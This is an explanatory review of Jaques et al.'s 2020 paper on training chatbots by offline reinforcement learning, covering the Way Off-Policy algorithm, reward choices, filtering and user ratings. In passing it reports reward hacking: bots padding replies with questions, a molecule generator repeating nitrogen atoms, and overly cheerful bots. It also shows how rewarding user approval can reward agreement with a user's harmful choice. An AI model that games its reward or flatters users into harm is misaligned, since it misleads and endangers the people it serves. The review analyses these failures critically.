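# "Human-Centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning" (Jaques et al., 2020)

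## Learning from recorded conversations: the problem and the 2019 method

*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen et al., 2020) describes a way to train a chatbot on records of conversations between people and earlier chatbots. Jaques and colleagues ask how a chatbot can use people's reactions to get better at conversation without also picking up harmful habits from them. Natasha Jaques and Judy Hanwen Shen contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Asma Ghandeharioun, Craig Ferguson, Agata Lapedriza, Noah Jones, Shixiang Shane Gu and Rosalind Picard. The group worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Google Research, and presented the paper in November 2020 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing.

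A dialog model is a neural network that writes the next reply in a conversation, one word at a time. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which the network reads a large body of human conversation and adjusts its weights until it predicts each next word well. Jaques and colleagues argue that this mostly produces models that memorise replies, because each turn of an open-ended conversation allows many acceptable replies and no perfect one. People are the best judges of which reply is better, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. They computed much of that reward from people's reactions in their messages, such as laughter.

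### Why not learn live?

Jaques et al. (2020) give Tay as an example of what can go wrong. Microsoft put this chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to talk with 18- to 24-year-olds in their own style. Microsoft said that the more people tweeted to Tay, the more it would learn to sound like a real person. The German broadcaster DW reported in *A racist machine* (2016) that users got Tay to post abuse of Jews and feminists in less than a day. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" and took the bot down.

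When a bot updates itself from live chat, nobody can check what it learns before its behaviour changes. Offline reinforcement learning makes that check possible. People chat with models whose weights stay fixed, and the developers save the transcripts, then clean the data, train on it and test the result. The protection comes from this order of work, because the learning rule itself does not detect harm. A reward for laughter would reinforce an abusive joke that made people laugh, unless someone had filtered the joke out first.

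Training on live conversation is also "exceedingly tedious", according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), especially in the early stages, when the program mostly produces nonsense and a person has to answer it. The tutorial traces offline training for dialogue back to a 2008 system for booking flights, and it cites the 2019 preprint that the present paper builds on as an example for open conversation. Recorded data also help when researchers are unsure what to reward, as Jaques et al. were. They could compute many rewards from the same transcripts afterwards and train a separate bot on each.

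### Words as actions

In reinforcement learning terms, the state s is the conversation so far, including the unfinished reply. The action a is the next token, usually a word but sometimes a punctuation mark, from a vocabulary of 20,000. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each token. Once the bot has finished a reply, the reward r comes from the person's response to it.

The basic quantity in Q-learning, the family of methods on which the authors build, is the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after choosing word a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. A neural network estimates it, and training pushes each estimate towards a target that the Bellman equation supplies:

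Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state after the word, and the maximum is over every possible next word a′. The discount γ is 0.5 in this work, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and one three steps away counts for an eighth. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies the values on the right-hand side and changes more slowly, which makes training more stable.

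In principle this works on data generated by anyone, since the update needs only a record of what happened, but it often fails badly in practice.

### Extrapolation error

At any point, a transcript records one next word and gives no direct evidence about the other 19,999 possible words. The network still estimates a value for each of them by generalising from other contexts. This can produce unrealistic values for state-action pairs missing from the data, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

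Such errors can be too high or too low, but the maximum in the Bellman target selects the estimates that are too high. Suppose every available word is really worth 0 and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. With 8 words to choose from, about the number of actions in a typical video game, the highest estimate will average 1.4. With 20,000 words, it will average about 4. The update then copies this overestimate into the estimate for the previous word, and from there it spreads to earlier words.

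An agent that can act eventually tries the overvalued action, receives a poor reward and corrects its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset never gets that correction. Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this matters with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of a standard algorithm at the same time on identical data, but only one copy controlled the robot and generated the data. The other copy performed far worse in every trial. Even with a million steps of expert behaviour to learn from, the algorithm soon drifted towards actions that no expert had taken, and its value estimates diverged.

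Jaques and colleagues call ordinary Q-learning on their recorded conversations Batch Q, and they print a sample of its output. Asked what's up, the bot answers with a run of half-formed questions, and its next reply begins "where did you say to me?". In the text, they use this sample to illustrate extrapolation error, since such phrases do not occur in the data. In the caption, they use it to illustrate a bot exploiting a reward for asking questions, by asking nothing else and filling every reply to the maximum length. Both could well be true, but we can't tell from one transcript how much of the nonsense comes from bad estimates and how much from a badly chosen reward.

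### The Way Off-Policy algorithm

Jaques et al. address this problem with Way Off-Policy learning (WOP). "Off-policy" is the standard term for learning from behaviour other than one's own. They added "way" because the models that produced the conversations used language quite unlike that of the bot being trained.

WOP begins with a prior model, a language model that has already learned from ordinary text to give each next word a probability p(a|s). The main one is VHRED, a recurrent network trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. WOP copies the prior model's weights into the Q-network and the target network. This helps because training on a recorded word corrects the estimate only for that word, while all the other words start from the prior model's scores, which already rank gibberish low. But this initialization is not enough on its own, since Batch Q starts from the same weights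 and drifts away from them.

The next ingredient is pessimism about uncertain values. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random part of a network on each pass. If the network has learned a value from plenty of data, the estimate barely moves when different parts go missing; if it is guessing, the estimate tends to jump about. WOP runs the target network M = 5 times with different parts switched off and takes the lowest result:

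Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1…5 of Q(s′, a′; dropout mask i)

Suppose the five passes give one word the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another word the values 0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4. The second word has the higher average (1.3 against 1.0) but the lower minimum (0.2 against 0.9), so using the minimum favors the first word. Five passes give only a rough lower bound, and the spread under dropout only approximates real uncertainty, but the method takes little computation. WOP needs only one Q-network, while Fujimoto and colleagues had trained a pair for a similar purpose.

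The central ingredient is KL-control. Instead of maximising reward alone, WOP maximises

E[r]/c − KL(π‖p)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the prior model. It is the average of log π − log p over the text that the policy itself produces. Written out for each word, the objective becomes a sum of

r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The term log p(a|s) penalizes improbable words. The penalty is about 0.5 for a word with a prior probability of 0.6, and almost 14 for one with a probability of one in a million. The term −log π(a|s) rewards the policy for spreading probability over more words, which matters because dialog models easily collapse into a handful of dull replies.

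The constant c divides the reward, so a larger c puts less weight on the reward and more on staying close to the prior model. The paper's appendix gives c = 2 and describes it as the "weight placed on RL reward vs. KL-divergence term", which could be misread to mean that a larger c favours the reward.

It remains to turn this objective into an update rule. Let Ψ(s, a) play the part of the Q-value and include the fine:

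Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log p(a|s) + γV(s′)

V(s) is the best average of Ψ(s, a) − log π(a|s) that any policy can reach from state s. If the probabilities must add up to one, the policy that reaches it is

π(a|s) = exp Ψ(s, a) / Σ exp Ψ(s, b)

where the sum runs over all words b. With this policy, Ψ(s, a) − log π(a|s) comes to the same number for every word, namely log Σ exp Ψ(s, b), so that number is V(s). Putting it back gives the Ψ-learning update:

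Ψ(s, a) ← r/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

The final update has the same form as the Bellman update, with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. Jaques et al. also tested a variant, KL-control Q, that keeps the KL penalty but uses ordinary Q-learning. The paper's equation for the policy, π = exp Ψ, omits the normalising division, so the probabilities need not add up to one. The discount γ appears in the final update but not in the objective, so the algorithm does not maximise exactly what the derivation starts from.

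### A worked example

In this example, only three words are possible, and the word being chosen is the last in the conversation, so there is no future value to include. The policy is then proportional to p · exp(r/c). The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Estimated reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy with c = 10 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
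| Policy with c = 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Policy with c = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the authors' setting of c = 2, the third word's probability doubles but stays low. A pure reward-maximiser such as Batch Q picks the word every time. If the reward of 2 is real, WOP loses much of it by picking the word so rarely. If the reward is an extrapolation error, WOP makes the mistake one time in ten, while Batch Q makes it every time.

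A large enough error in the estimated reward will still outweigh the penalty, however. If the network had estimated the third word's reward at 10, the policy with c = 2 would choose that word 86% of the time. The dropout minimum is therefore useful as well, because it can reduce an extreme overestimate before it reaches the policy.

Jaques and colleagues say the soft maximum reduces overestimation because it avoids a hard choice among noisy values. This explanation is incomplete, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest exponent, so a soft maximum alone can't lower the value. The prior probability inside each term lowers it. In the example with c = 2, the best word on reward alone is worth 2/2 = 1, but the soft value of the state is 0.27 because that word has a prior probability of only one twentieth.

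### The rival method

The main comparison in the paper is with Batch Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an earlier method by Fujimoto and colleagues for the same problem. In BCQ, a generative model produces candidate actions that resemble the recorded ones, another network adjusts each candidate within a narrow range, and the method selects the candidate with the highest value under the Q-network. BCQ imitates the data when it uses a single candidate with no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates grows without limit. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in finite problems without randomness, a simplified version learns a policy that does at least as well as whatever policy generated the data, starting from any state in the data.

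Jaques and colleagues adapted BCQ to words and named the result DBCQ, for discrete BCQ. It draws several words from the prior model and keeps the one with the highest Q-value. In the three-word example, the third word would appear about 10% of the time with two draws and about 40% with ten. DBCQ would choose it whenever it appeared, whether its estimated Q-value was 2 or 10. A large error therefore does less damage than under WOP, but a tiny difference between two estimates decides the choice as fully as a large one. DBCQ also doesn't use the prior model to calculate the Q-values, so they can keep drifting even while the drawn words remain sensible.

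To make the comparison fair, Jaques et al. gave DBCQ the same kind of fully trained language model and the same dropout minimum, and they thank Scott Fujimoto for approving the algorithm. But a word can't be adjusted slightly, so they had to leave out BCQ's adjusting network, which they concede "may be critical to achieving good performance with BCQ". Beating DBCQ is therefore weaker evidence against BCQ in general.

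### Where the method came from

KL-control is older than this project, and Jaques had already used it to improve neural networks that write sequences. *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a paper for a 2017 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), applied it to music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017, is the fuller treatment. It contains the derivation of Ψ-learning given above, with the policy correctly normalised, and its experiments confirmed that a larger c keeps the output closer to the prior model.

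In *Sequence Tutor*, the prior model was a network trained on 30,000 songs, and the reward came from hand-written rules of melody. The extra training reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. The team then applied the method to strings of characters that encode drug-like molecules, where the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%. However, the model learned to collect reward by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or long chains of carbon, and the researchers had to add penalties by hand. Even then it favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because the prior model already gave carbon a high probability, and a KL penalty does little to stop a model from exploiting the reward with outputs that the prior rates as probable.

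In these experiments, the program could generate new sequences and have them scored immediately. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, a preprint the same eight authors posted on 30 June 2019, moved to a fixed set of human conversations. It already sets out WOP in full, with the same formulas and settings. A revised version, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2020), drops "Implicit" from the title. The index ML Anthology lists this version under ICLR 2020, but it gives the same label to the 2017 workshop paper on music, so the listing does not establish that the main conference accepted the revised version.

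The 2020 paper lists WOP, "a new offline RL method", as its first contribution and does not cite the preprint, although the idea dates from June 2019. This is acceptable, since researchers commonly treat a preprint and the conference paper that grows out of it as one piece of work, and the acknowledgements thank two colleagues for help with "re-framing" and rewriting. The 2020 paper also drops model averaging, which combined several trained models into a stronger prior, though the acknowledgements still thank Fujimoto for suggesting it.

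## What changed in 2020: data, filtering and rewards

The algorithm dates from 2019, so most of what is new in the 2020 paper is the material the researchers trained it on. They had three times as many conversations, filtered out some abusive language, and checked their rewards against users' votes.

### The website and the conversations

The conversations come from a public website the group had built for an earlier study. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* that researchers usually judge chatbots too narrowly, by showing people a single reply to a fixed excerpt of dialogue. A bot that says "i'm sorry" to everything can pass that test. On the website, people chatted with a bot about whatever they liked. They could click an up or down arrow beside each reply, and after at least three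 turns they could end the chat and rate the bot.

For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 dialog models with different architectures, training texts and extra objectives, such as keeping track of sentiment. This variety is useful because offline learning can only use rewards to compare recorded replies, and 40 different models will produce a wider range of replies than one.

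*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, the 2019 preprint, used 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. By 2020 the researchers had 46,061 pairs. That is still small compared with the Reddit corpus used to train the prior model, which contained 109,000 conversations with a median of seven messages each, according to Ghandeharioun and colleagues.

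The site's chat window showed users an estimate of their mood, produced by the same sentiment detector that later supplied part of the reward. Seeing this estimate may have influenced what users typed, and the researchers report no check for this.

### The filter

Because people sometimes abuse chatbots, Jaques and colleagues removed one-character responses, profanities and invalid inputs before training. This removed 882 pairs, or 1.9%, and left 45,179. They don't report how many of the 882 contained profanity, or which words they counted as profane. The preprint describes no filtering, so this safeguard is new in 2020.

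The filter protects against harmful influence that users have through the reward, for example by laughing at an abusive joke. The algorithm never learns to copy users' messages directly, including any swearing, because the recorded actions are the earlier bots' words. Two of the 2020 rewards give users more direct influence, because they are higher when the bot's reply resembles the user's message, so a bot that threw an insult back at the user would score well on both.

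### Choosing rewards by votes

In the preprint, the researchers combined seven hand-picked rewards. Four measured the user's reaction: sentiment, improvement in sentiment over the conversation, laughter, and the number of words the user typed. The other three measured conversation length, questions from the bot, and similarity in meaning between the bot's reply and the user's message.

For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate rewards and compared their values for replies that users had upvoted, downvoted or not voted on. A reward that tracks satisfaction should be higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length and specificity, which measures how rare the words in a message are, both failed this test.

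The formula for the length reward may explain its failure. In a conversation of N turns, reply number n earned

γ^(N−n) · N

With γ set to 0.5, as it was in training, the ninth reply in a ten-turn conversation earns 5, the eighth earns 2.5, and the first earns about 0.02. Most of the credit goes to the replies just before the user left. Those replies can easily be bad, since Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that many people left after expressing negative sentiment and tended to leave when the bot's replies had little to do with what they had said.

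Checking rewards against votes is an improvement on choosing them by intuition, although Jaques and colleagues concede that people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. There could still be enough votes to check rewards, because comparing averages takes far less data than training a bot.

The votes did not fully determine the choice of rewards, however. The appendix lists four rewards on the bot's own text that tracked the votes: sentiment, laughter and two measures of repetition. The final set replaces the bot's laughter with a reward for questions, and the researchers do not explain why. They also set the weights by hand. They tried only three sets, starting with equal weights, and picked the one whose bots they liked best in conversation.

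### The eight rewards

| Reward | Weight | Text it is computed from |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 0.10 | User's response |
| User laughter | 0.10 | User's response |
| Sentence similarity | 0.15 | User's message and bot's reply |
| Word similarity | 0.15 | User's message and bot's reply |
| Bot question | 0.10 | Bot's reply |
| Bot sentiment | 0.10 | Bot's reply |
| Bot repetition within a reply | 0.15 | Bot's reply |
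| Bot repetition across the conversation | 0.15 | Bot's replies |

Both sentiment rewards rely on DeepMoji, a neural network trained on a huge number of tweets to predict which emojis they contained. Given a message, DeepMoji assigns a probability to each of 64 common emojis. Jaques and colleagues gave each emoji a weight, high for happy ones and low for unhappy ones, and the sentiment score is the weighted sum of the probabilities. In an invented example, if DeepMoji gave 70% to a smiling face with a weight of 1 and 30% to a crying face with a weight of −1, the message would score 0.4.

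The laughter reward counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's response. The score is therefore the same whether the user enjoys the bot's joke or is laughing at its nonsense.

The repetition penalty is based on the number of words that occur more than once, excluding very common words such as "the". The program calculates it separately within each reply and across the conversation. The question reward gives half a point for a question word such as "what" or "why" and half a point for a question mark. Word similarity measures the overlap between the words in the user's message and the reply. Sentence similarity uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with related meanings get similar lists even if they share no words.

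Only user sentiment and user laughter measure the user's reaction alone, and together they carry 20% of the weight. In the preprint, rewards of this kind carried about 58%, or 70% if we count conversation length. Half the weight in 2020 goes to features of the bot's own text, which a program could score without a human in the conversation. Weights are only a rough guide to influence, since a reward that varies a lot between replies has more influence than a steady one with the same weight. Still, the drop is odd for a paper about learning from people's reactions.

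The users' votes partly make up for this, because they helped decide which features of the bot's text to reward. But that is a much more limited way of learning from people. Once the votes had shown that users generally dislike repetition, the bot lost points for repeating itself whether or not the particular user minded.

### Protection against harmful output

Offline training, the filter and KL-control each somewhat reduce the risk that people will teach the bot harmful behaviour.

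The value of testing a bot before release depends on what the developers test for. Jaques and colleagues saved each bot at three points in its training, then chatted with the saved versions themselves to choose the best one. They then recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to chat with the bots and rate them. These steps tested conversation quality, and the researchers describe no attempt to provoke the bots into saying something harmful and no standard that a bot had to meet before strangers could talk to it.

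The profanity filter removes some abuse from the training data, but it can't detect harm in polite language. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped taking their pills, the bot answers "that's great! what pills did you stop taking?", and the user replies "haha thanks, i feel amazing". The exchange contains no profanity and would do well on all eight rewards. The bot's reply is cheerful, asks a question, stays on topic, reuses the user's words and doesn't repeat itself, and the user laughs and responds cheerfully. Rewarding a bot for pleasing users can easily become rewarding it for agreeing with them, even when what they have just said makes agreement harmful.

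The filter also applies only to the recorded conversations, so it doesn't change what the prior model learned earlier. KL-control keeps the bot close to that prior model. This protects well against an eccentric group of users who try to make the bot behave strangely, but it makes offensive language harder to train away if the prior model already gives it high probability.

The group had evidence of this problem. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, note that dialog models trained on online forums and film scripts produce malicious, offensive and biased language. They trained VHRED, the network that serves as the prior model in the 2020 paper, on the same Reddit corpus, and 1.5% of its responses to 10,000 test messages contained swearing. The corpus comes from a forum for friendly casual conversation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues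 had left out comments marked as deleted or removed, but they describe no filter for offensive language.

Saleh and colleagues also trained their bots to avoid toxic replies. A classifier estimated the probability that a reply was toxic, and they subtracted that probability from the reward. The classifier was a fairly simple statistical model trained on 160,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. The bots practised by talking to a fixed copy of themselves, so no human had to read the early attempts. This training cut the share of responses with swear words to less than a third of what it had been. Swear words are a crude measure of harm, but counting them was a sensible check because it did not rely on the classifier used for the reward.

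This did not clearly make conversation worse, either. Saleh and colleagues trained a bot on a mix of five rewards, with a small weight on toxicity, and users gave it 14.49 out of 28, against 14.27 for plain VHRED. That gap is too small to mean much. The result depended on their training method, which adjusts the meaning of a whole reply as well as its individual words. The 2019 offline method came last of the six systems in that comparison, with 11.17.

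In 2020, Jaques and colleagues computed a toxicity reward with the same classifier but left it out of the final eight rewards without explaining why. The appendix does not list it among the rewards that tracked users' votes, so they may have dropped it for that reason. Tracking votes is a poor test for choosing a safety measure. If toxic replies were rare in the data, or if some users found them funny, low toxicity would not predict upvotes but would still be worth having.

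None of the paper's results tables reports how toxic the trained bots were. The tables cover users' ratings, votes and positive reactions, and the charts cover sentiment, laughter and repetition. This gap is surprising, because the researchers already had the classifier and could have counted swear words without recruiting new participants. They designed the system to address the risk of harmful teaching but did not measure whether the design works. A direct test would have been to train one bot on the filtered pairs and another on the same pairs plus conversations in which users encourage abuse, and compare what the two bots say.

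In fairness to Jaques et al., none of the three contributions they list (the algorithm, the experiments comparing it with other methods, and the rewards) is a claim about toxicity. They also suggest that developers could use the algorithm to make a bot "appropriate, positive, and polite", even if some users then enjoy the conversation less. That is plausible, since the algorithm works with any reward that a program can compute from the transcripts. But positivity is the only one of those three qualities for which the 2020 bots had a dedicated reward.

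Jaques and colleagues collected their conversations and annotations from online task workers in the United States. They say that developers should collect representative and diverse data before deploying a system trained this way. This matters for safety as well as quality, because people in different places disagree about which jokes are funny and which words are offensive.

The transcripts also contain personal information, such as users' names, ages and locations, which the filter evidently did not remove. An ethics board had approved the study, but the researchers concluded that they could not release the conversations in that form. They published their code, so others can run the algorithm on new data, but outsiders can't inspect the 45,179 pairs to see how much abuse the filter missed.

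## What the tests found

Jaques and colleagues recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker talked to seven or eight bots, sent each bot at least six messages, and then rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The total rating is the sum of these five scores, from 5 to 35. The study produced 600 sets of ratings, with 40 for each bot in the results below.

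Two more measures come from the chats themselves. The votes score adds up the arrows users clicked, and human reward measures how positively users reacted in their messages. The researchers report both as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, without margins of error.

The researchers tuned the bots by chatting with them, so their own taste could have favoured one method over another. However, every offline method used the same reward weights, and the researchers chose from three saved versions of each. The tuning also can't explain the paper's most awkward result, that users preferred the model with no reinforcement learning.

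### KL-control against the other offline methods

| Bot | Fluency | Diversity | Total rating | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VHRED | 3.83 | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 2.88 | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ (full WOP) | 2.73 | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 1.49 | 3.22 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 2.15 | 1.60 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
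| Batch Q | 2.85 | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

"Untrained" here means VHRED as it was before reinforcement learning, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

The two KL-control bots received the highest total ratings of the five trained bots. Jaques and colleagues compared them with DBCQ and the two Batch Q bots using an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The result was F = 7.328 (p < .005), so differences this large would rarely arise by chance if the methods were equally good.

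That test compares all the groups together, so it doesn't show which pairs differ. Both KL-control bots are clearly ahead of plain Batch Q, but their lead over DBCQ is less certain. Full WOP leads DBCQ by 1.13 points and KL-control Q leads it by 2.01, each with a margin of error of about 2.1. These margins assume that all ratings are independent, although each worker rated several bots. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found that some people on the same site gave significantly higher ratings than others, so comparing bots within each worker's ratings might have given a more precise answer.

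DBCQ has the best diversity rating of the trained bots and the worst fluency rating, probably for the same reason. A chart in the paper's appendix shows that networks trained without a KL penalty move quickly away from the prior model and keep moving away throughout training. DBCQ draws candidate words from the prior model but uses one of these networks to choose among them. Its choices become close to random, which makes its replies look varied but less fluent.

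The results give little evidence that the dropout minimum helps. Fluency was lower with it (2.15) than without it (2.85), although Jaques and colleagues report "modest improvements in Fluency". The total rating was 0.68 higher with it, well within the margin of error. KL-control Q, which keeps the penalty but uses ordinary Q-learning, did slightly better than full WOP, so most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty.

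### Warm reactions, low ratings

Users reacted more warmly to the KL-control bots than to any other bot in the table. The paper's sample conversation suggests that they were responding to the bots' friendliness. In it, a KL-control bot answers a greeting by saying it hopes the user has a great day, and the user thanks it for being sweet. In its next reply, the bot says twice in one sentence that it is excited. Most people would return a friendly greeting, but they would tire of the friendliness if the bot had little else to offer.

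Human reward is a doubtful measure of success. Batch Q scored slightly higher on it than the untrained model, although users gave Batch Q the lowest total rating of all. Across the six bots in the table, the correlation between human reward and total rating is only about 0.16, while the correlation between votes and total rating is 0.96. Six bots are very few for a correlation, but the results give little support to the idea that pleasant reactions in the chat mean users are satisfied.

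### Why users preferred the untrained model

The untrained model beat the better KL-control bot by 3.85 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5. It had higher averages on all five ratings and got more upvotes, with a votes score of 0.27 against 0.09. An earlier study makes it unlikely that the untrained model scored well just because its raters happened to be generous. In that study, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had people rate VHRED trained on the Reddit corpus, and its five averages added up to about 17.4.

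Jaques and colleagues attribute the trained bots' lower ratings to repetition. They suggest that, with few recorded conversations to learn from, the bots settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards in the data. The ratings partly support this, since diversity shows the largest gap of the five qualities rated, with 4.05 for the untrained model against 2.65 and 2.30 for the KL-control bots. By a separate count, the trained bots also repeated words more, both within replies and across conversations. But diversity accounts for only a little over a third of the gap in total rating. Fluency accounts for about another quarter, so the trained bots had also become worse at writing sentences.

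The repetition is surprising because 30% of the reward's weight went to penalties for it. The bot probably repeats itself partly because its network receives only the last five messages of a conversation. A chat with six messages from the user has about twelve in all, so by the end the bot's first replies are no longer in its input and it can't avoid repeating them. The KL penalty also does little to prevent repetition, because it depends on how probable a reply is in its immediate context, and a stock phrase can be probable every time.

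Jaques later gave a similar account on the podcast Talk RL. Jaques said that the team had very little data and that the bot had probably overfitted to it, learning the quirks of those particular conversations. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy for reward, and here it produced a small set of behaviours that exploited the reward. The bot was overly positive and polite, and Jaques jokingly called it "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train".

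Jaques and colleagues argue in their defence that appropriate or polite language can be worth some loss of enjoyment, and they do show that a reward can control tone. A bot they trained only to sound positive wrote more positive replies than either the untrained model or VHRED-EI, a larger version of VHRED that had learned to track sentiment during ordinary training. Users also wrote more positive messages to it.

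That control came with lower ratings, however. The positive bot's total rating was 12.05, about four points below the untrained model's, and its diversity rating was 1.88. The researchers also noticed that training made the bots more polite, cheerful and supportive, and they wrote lists of phrases, such as "no worries" and "you're not alone", to measure this. They don't report how often each bot used the phrases, so a developer can't weigh the gain in politeness against the lower ratings.

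In the abstract, the researchers mention only the improvement over other offline methods. But the main results table includes the untrained model, and in the discussion they concede that their rewards "proved insufficient to achieve higher human quality ratings". They leave open what a developer should reward instead.

### Implicit signals and manual votes

To find out which rewards were useful, Jaques and colleagues trained eight more bots with WOP, each on a different reward. One learned from users' votes on individual replies. Its results bear on one of their main claims, that a bot learns better from people's ordinary reactions than from explicit feedback.

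| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Total rating | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot repetition (penalty) | 2.48 | 2.95 | 15.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Word similarity | 2.58 | 2.98 | 14.60 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Manual votes | 2.53 | 2.88 | 14.53 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| User sentiment | 2.60 | 2.90 | 14.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| User laughter | 2.53 | 3.05 | 14.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Bot question | 2.43 | 2.63 | 14.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
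| Sentence similarity | 2.05 | 2.38 | 12.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Bot sentiment | 1.90 | 1.88 | 12.05 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

These results are weak evidence for the claim in the paper's caption that implicit signals outperform manual votes. The bot trained on user sentiment scored higher on quality than the one trained on manual votes, but only by 2.60 to 2.53, with a margin of about half a point on each figure. On total rating, manual votes scored slightly higher than user sentiment and user laughter, the two rewards that measure only a user's reaction. The confidence intervals on these totals are about two points either way, so the three bots are effectively tied.

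The votes score gives the claim a little more support. The bot that learned from votes ranked seventh of the eight in votes from new users, even though it was trained to earn them. This is probably because votes are scarce. Most replies get no vote, while every message has a sentiment score, which is a practical reason to use implicit signals. But their being more plentiful doesn't show that they produced a better bot in this study.

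The bot whose only reward was a penalty for repeating itself got the highest total rating, 15.48. That reward is calculated from the bot's own text and doesn't use human reactions. The bot's total was about level with the untrained model's. Its empathy rating was higher (3.65 against 3.08), but its diversity rating was more than a point lower. The penalty seems to have reduced the damage from training but not eliminated it.

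All eight bots also have higher total ratings than the full WOP bot in the first table, which learned from the combined reward and scored 11.30. The eight average 14.03, though the bot that learned to sound positive is only slightly ahead of the WOP bot. This is discouraging for the hand-weighted combination of rewards.

Some of the single-reward bots may have done well because training changed them little. When a reward is usually zero, as with votes, the KL penalty dominates and the bot stays close to the untrained model, which users liked. A bot trained with WOP and no reward would have been a useful comparison. If it had scored 14 or 15, most of these rewards would have added nothing, and if it had scored lower, the learning method would have been partly responsible for the shortfall.

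Human reward again did not track satisfaction. The bot that learned to sound positive drew the warmest reactions of the eight but had the lowest total rating. Even the bots trained directly on users' sentiment and laughter drew less warm reactions. Users may reply cheerfully to a cheerful bot, whatever they think of the conversation.

### The 2019 study

The second experiment in the 2020 paper's appendix, which used VHRED-EI as the prior model, appears to be the 2019 study reported again, although the appendix describes it as a replication. The trained bots' ratings match those in the 2019 preprint, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, for which 90 workers gave 718 ratings after at least three turns with each bot. The single rewards listed in the appendix also suggest this, since they are manual votes and the preprint's seven rewards,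 including conversation length, which the researchers had dropped by 2020.

In both the 2019 study and the later 2020 study with VHRED, KL-control did better than the other offline methods. In 2019, full WOP had a total rating of 14.67 and KL-control Q had 13.98, against 10.58 for DBCQ. The appendix gives Batch Q a total of 11.91, but its five ratings add up to only 10.92, so the total is probably a misprint. Full WOP came first among the trained bots in 2019 and second in 2020, so neither Ψ-learning nor ordinary Q-learning is clearly better once the KL penalty is in place.

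The warmer reactions appeared in only one of the two studies. In a footnote to the passage about users' positive responses, Jaques and colleagues say the appendix experiment produced the same findings. But in the appendix, full WOP has a human reward of 0.03, the same as Batch Q with the dropout minimum, and KL-control Q has 0.01. The preprint has yet another set of human-reward figures beside the same ratings.

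The appendix adds a row for untrained VHRED-EI to the 2019 results. That model's total rating was 18.59, almost four points above full WOP and about three above the best single-reward bot. The 2020 paper reports these bots' shortfall more fully than the preprint, which mentioned it only in a footnote, without figures.

The new row also allows a very rough check on whether lack of data caused the shortfall. The 2020 bots learned from about three times as many recorded exchanges as the 2019 bots. The gap between the untrained model and the best bot with the combined reward was 3.92 points in 2019 and 3.85 in 2020, so these figures show no sign that the problem was shrinking as the data grew. They can't rule out a benefit from more data, because the prior model, the rewards and the raters all differed. Both datasets were also tiny, so tripling the data may not have been enough.

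The 2019 results are better evidence for the claim about implicit signals than the 2020 ones. The bot that learned from user sentiment had a total rating of 15.40, against 13.00 for the bot that learned from votes, a difference slightly larger than its margin of error. But the bot that learned from user laughter scored 12.98, no better than the one that learned from votes. User sentiment was also the best of seven rewards, so some of its lead could be due to chance.

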